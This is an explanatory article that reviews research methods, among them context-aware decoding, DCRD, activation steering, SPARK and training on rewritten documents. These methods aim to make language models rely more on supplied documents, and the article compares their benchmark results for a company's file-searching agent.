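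Longer reasoning helped GPT-5.1 a little on CL-bench, raising its score from 21.2% with low reasoning effort to 23.7% with high effort. The gain reached 5.9 points on management tasks. GPT-5.2, however, gained almost nothing, or got worse, on several kinds of task.

Tests closer to office work also give mixed results. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was nearly indistinguishable from the older and much smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on open-ended business tasks. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents carry out 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files in total. They have to check client records for issues the client may have overlooked. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. However, an attempt needed a score of at least 95% to pass, and the results don't separate missed files from bad tax reasoning.

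### The same agent with different models

*DRBench* compares backbone models inside the same agent. The scores below are for the agent without a research plan, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Backbone model | Recall | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% or 16.2%, depending on the table | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.6% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8% | 86.9% |
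| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 93.4% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 more than doubled recall, even when compared with the higher of GPT-4o's two scores. This gain was far larger than the one GPT-5 got from receiving the files directly, and the gap between the two models was even wider for company facts alone.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the ranking. Llama has more than five times as many as Qwen but found fewer facts.

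Report quality again predicted recall poorly. DeepSeek's reports scored lowest in the table for quality but contained more of the reference facts than GPT-4o's or Llama's.

The developers also asked five people to compare claims from GPT-5 and Llama on 11 tasks. For each reference fact, the annotators saw the matching claim from each model, or a blank if there was none. They usually rated both as bad because the claims were missing. When they had a preference, they chose GPT-5 61.1% of the time.

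None of this shows which of its abilities made the difference. GPT-5 may write better queries, choose facts better, or more often include the dates the judge requires.

### Comparing predictions with and without the document

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced *context-aware decoding*, which computes the scores twice, once with the document and once without, and amplifies the difference:

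*p* = softmax[(1 + α) *s*<sub>with</sub> − α *s*<sub>without</sub>]

Here *s* is the score, and α sets the strength of the correction, with α = 0 giving the model's normal behavior. In terms of probabilities, each candidate gets a weight of *p*<sub>with</sub><sup>1+α</sup> ÷ *p*<sub>without</sub><sup>α</sup>, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a passage names Musk as the head of Twitter, but the model remembers Dorsey. In this made-up example, the model gives Musk a probability of 10% without the passage and 40% with it, and gives Dorsey 90% and 60%. If α is 1, Musk's weight is 0.4² ÷ 0.1 = 1.6 and Dorsey's is 0.6² ÷ 0.9 = 0.4. Dividing Musk's weight by the total raises his probability to 80%, so the model follows the passage.

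The same formula can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 95% from memory and 80% after reading a clumsy but accurate passage. The right word's weight is 0.8² ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.67, while the wrong word's is 0.2² ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. The formula ranks the wrong word higher, even though the model gave the right word a higher probability both with and without the passage.

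Later methods try to avoid this by varying the strength of the correction. AdaCAD makes it stronger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DCRD, which first uses a small classifier to predict from the model's attention whether the passage conflicts with memory. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model answers normally. Otherwise, DCRD applies the correction and adjusts α at each token.

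They tested these methods on Llama 3 8B, among other models:

| Method | NQ-Swap (false passages) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 47.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.0% | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| AdaCAD | 58.3% | 65.2% | 86.3% |
| DCRD | 65.3% | 73.4% | 88.0% |

A fixed correction made the model follow false passages more often but lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, by 33 points. DCRD avoided nearly all of that loss.

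It's less clear that DCRD's adjustment works as described. The correction is supposed to weaken when the model already relies on the passage. But the published formula measures this reliance as attention to the model's own output divided by total attention, which rises when the model attends less to the passage. Either the formula contains a misprint or the adjustment works in the wrong direction. The classifier could still work, since it can learn from the measure whether it rises or falls with reliance on the passage.

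John Doe's agent has no remembered figure to use instead of the 8%, so the correction could help mainly when the model chooses between a general sentence and one about Lee's Market. But it would favour any word that the files made more likely, including words from distractors.

### Steering the model towards its context

*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Shih and colleagues swapped activations along such a direction to study how models choose between memory and context. Lou, Hu and colleagues later used a similar direction to change that choice (*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, October 2026).

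They asked a model a question, such as what the capital of France is, first by itself and then after a sentence claiming that it is Lyon. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly from memory but wrongly after reading the false sentence. They then found the layer where the average activations for the two prompts pointed in the most different directions, and subtracted one average from the other:

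*v* = average activation for the question alone − average activation with the false sentence

To steer the model on a new prompt, they replaced the activation *h* at the prompt's last token with *h* + α*v*. A positive α steers the model towards its memory, and a negative α steers it towards the context.

On NQ-Swap, steering towards context raised the share of answers that Qwen3-8B took from the passage from 36.7% to 56.0%, and the share for Llama 3.1 8B from 49.4% to 55.5%. Steering had less effect when the prompt contained stronger evidence. At the strongest level tested, Llama followed the context 73.5% of the time without steering, and steering added only 1.3 points.

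Lou and colleagues then applied the direction to other tasks without recalculating it. Llama improved from 62.0% to 82.0% on RGB, a test with deliberately false documents. On CRAG, where the retrieved passages can be long, out of date or only partly relevant, it improved from 23.7% to 25.8%. Company files are more like CRAG's passages, so the smaller gain is probably a better guide to what a company could expect.

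The results on long conversations are more encouraging, though uneven. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on LoCoMo-Plus but only from 42.8% to 43.8% on LongMemEval. In these tests, the needed fact may appear many turns before the question and need not contradict the model's prior knowledge, which makes them closer to the example of the missing waste figure than the false claim about France is.

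The direction also didn't transfer equally well between sets of simple conflicts. When Lou and colleagues applied the direction from NQ-Swap to CounterFact, another set of false claims, Llama's use of the context rose only from 60.0% to 60.7%. Shih and colleagues had found similar limits.

### Adjusting the layers that store facts

Each layer of a language model contains a *feed-forward network*, and researchers think these networks store much of the model's factual knowledge. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a control to each network that can raise or lower its contribution for every token.

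If *h* is the activation entering the network, the calculation, leaving out a normalisation step, is

*h*<sub>next</sub> = *h* + *a* × FFN(*h*), where *a* = 2σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

The function σ outputs values between 0 and 1, so *a* ranges from 0 to 2. Training starts with *a* at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, and adjusts only *w* and *b*, which make up less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. The model generates several answers to each question, and training updates *w* and *b* using a reward for correct answers in the required format.

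Li and colleagues tested SPARK on six question sets with supplied passages, scoring answers by how many words they shared with the reference answers. The average score rose from 56.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 75.1 to 75.9 for the larger Qwen3-8B.

Much of the small model's gain probably has little to do with memory. On the three sets where the researchers removed parts of the reward, the model's average rose from 59.9 without SPARK to 65.2 when the reward covered only the answer's format. Adding the reward for correct content raised it to 69.1, so more than half of the gain came without that reward.

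Qwen3-8B's scores, like GPT-5's results in DRBench, count against a simple link between how much a model knows and how much it neglects the documents it is given. Without passages, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 10.8, so the larger model remembered more. But it also scored 19 points higher when both models had the passages.

Other methods can make a capable model worse, so a company can't assume that a correction developed on a weak model will help a stronger one. CoRect, a 2026 method, compares predictions with and without the context and then adjusts the model's activations. It raised the small model's average to 60.8 but lowered the larger model's from 75.1 to 61.0.

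### Training on rewritten documents

Dou and colleagues proposed training models on documents containing knowledge they hadn't seen before. Ordinary public documents are a poor source for this because a model may answer questions about them from memory. Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the documents:

1. They collected 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions, company filings and technical standards. A model changed the names and numbers and rearranged some of the contents.
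2. A model wrote questions about each document and a list of at least seven requirements for each answer.
3. A large model, the "teacher", answered every question both with and without the document. The researchers kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the requirements, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points.
4. A smaller model, the "student", learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and answers for the 9,625 examples that remained.

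The third step is a closed-book test, used here to select training data. In one check, a model answered every question about a well-known technical standard correctly without the document, but scored nearly zero after the researchers rewrote the standard.

The student, Qwen3.6-35B, improved from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench. A further stage of training, which rewarded it for meeting requirements, raised its score to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% of its teacher, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. Training on only 1,000 examples raised the student's score from 13.7% to 20.2%.

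It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from learning to use documents. The student also improved from 47.4% to 63.8% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles with no documents to read, so it may have learned to reason better in general from its teacher. Removing the closed-book check from a smaller training set lowered the CL-bench score by only 1.4 points. Training another student on the same teacher's answers to ordinary questions would help separate the two effects.

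The training data also closely resembled CL-bench. It covered 16 of the benchmark's 18 subject categories, and the second stage used the benchmark's instructions for judging answers. The student improved less on *CL-bench Life*, from 8.4% to 13.8%. The everyday chats and notes in that benchmark look less like the training documents.

Most of the improvement on CL-bench was on tasks based on invented material. Performance on those rose from 17.5% to 32.9%, compared with a rise from 9.0% to 14.1% on tasks based on public documents. This is promising for private files, whose contents are also new to the model. But the tasks based on public documents may simply have been harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

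The second stage of training increased the median answer length from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens and made the model fail requirements against making things up about 2% more often. Extra facts from the files would be less useful in a company report if they came with extra invented ones.

### From supplied passages to company files

The table compares what researchers used to test each method with the work that John Doe's agent has to do.

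| Method | Test material | Models |
|---|---|---|
| DCRD | Short questions with supplied passages | Four models, 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| Steering | Short questions, retrieved passages, long conversations and writing rules | Mainly four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| SPARK | Short questions with supplied passages | Mainly two models, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters |
| Training on rewritten documents | Detailed tasks with the material supplied | One model, 35 billion parameters |
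| Stronger backbone model | Reports from several company files and the web | Several, including GPT-5 |

Only the comparison of backbone models used agents that searched a company's files and wrote reports. The other methods start with the relevant material already in the context, so their results don't show whether these methods would improve an agent's queries. The training method is the closest of these to John Doe's task because its tests require longer answers that meet many requirements.

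Limited access to the model also restricts which methods a company can use. Context-aware decoding requires the scores for all candidate tokens, while steering and SPARK change the model's internal calculations. A company that rents a closed model over the internet generally can't get those scores or change those calculations. It could use the training method only if the model's developer lets customers train it.

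### The cost of deferring to a wrong document

Some of these scores count a false answer as a success. In NQ-Swap, the passage contains a wrong name, and a model gets credit for repeating it. DCRD's improvement from 47.2% to 65.3% therefore means Llama repeated the false name more often. Much the same applies to the large gain from steering on RGB.

Steering towards context can also hurt when there is no conflict. Lou and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions that the model had answered with 100% accuracy, and accuracy fell to between 85.5% and 91.7%.

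DCRD predicts whether the sources conflict, not which one is right, so it could make a model that had learned the new compliance date for FSMA 204 more likely to use the old date from an outdated memo. SPARK is more flexible because its controls can strengthen or weaken the contribution of the model's memory. Li and colleagues report that, on average, SPARK matched or beat the best competing method both when only the passage was right and when only the model's memory was right.
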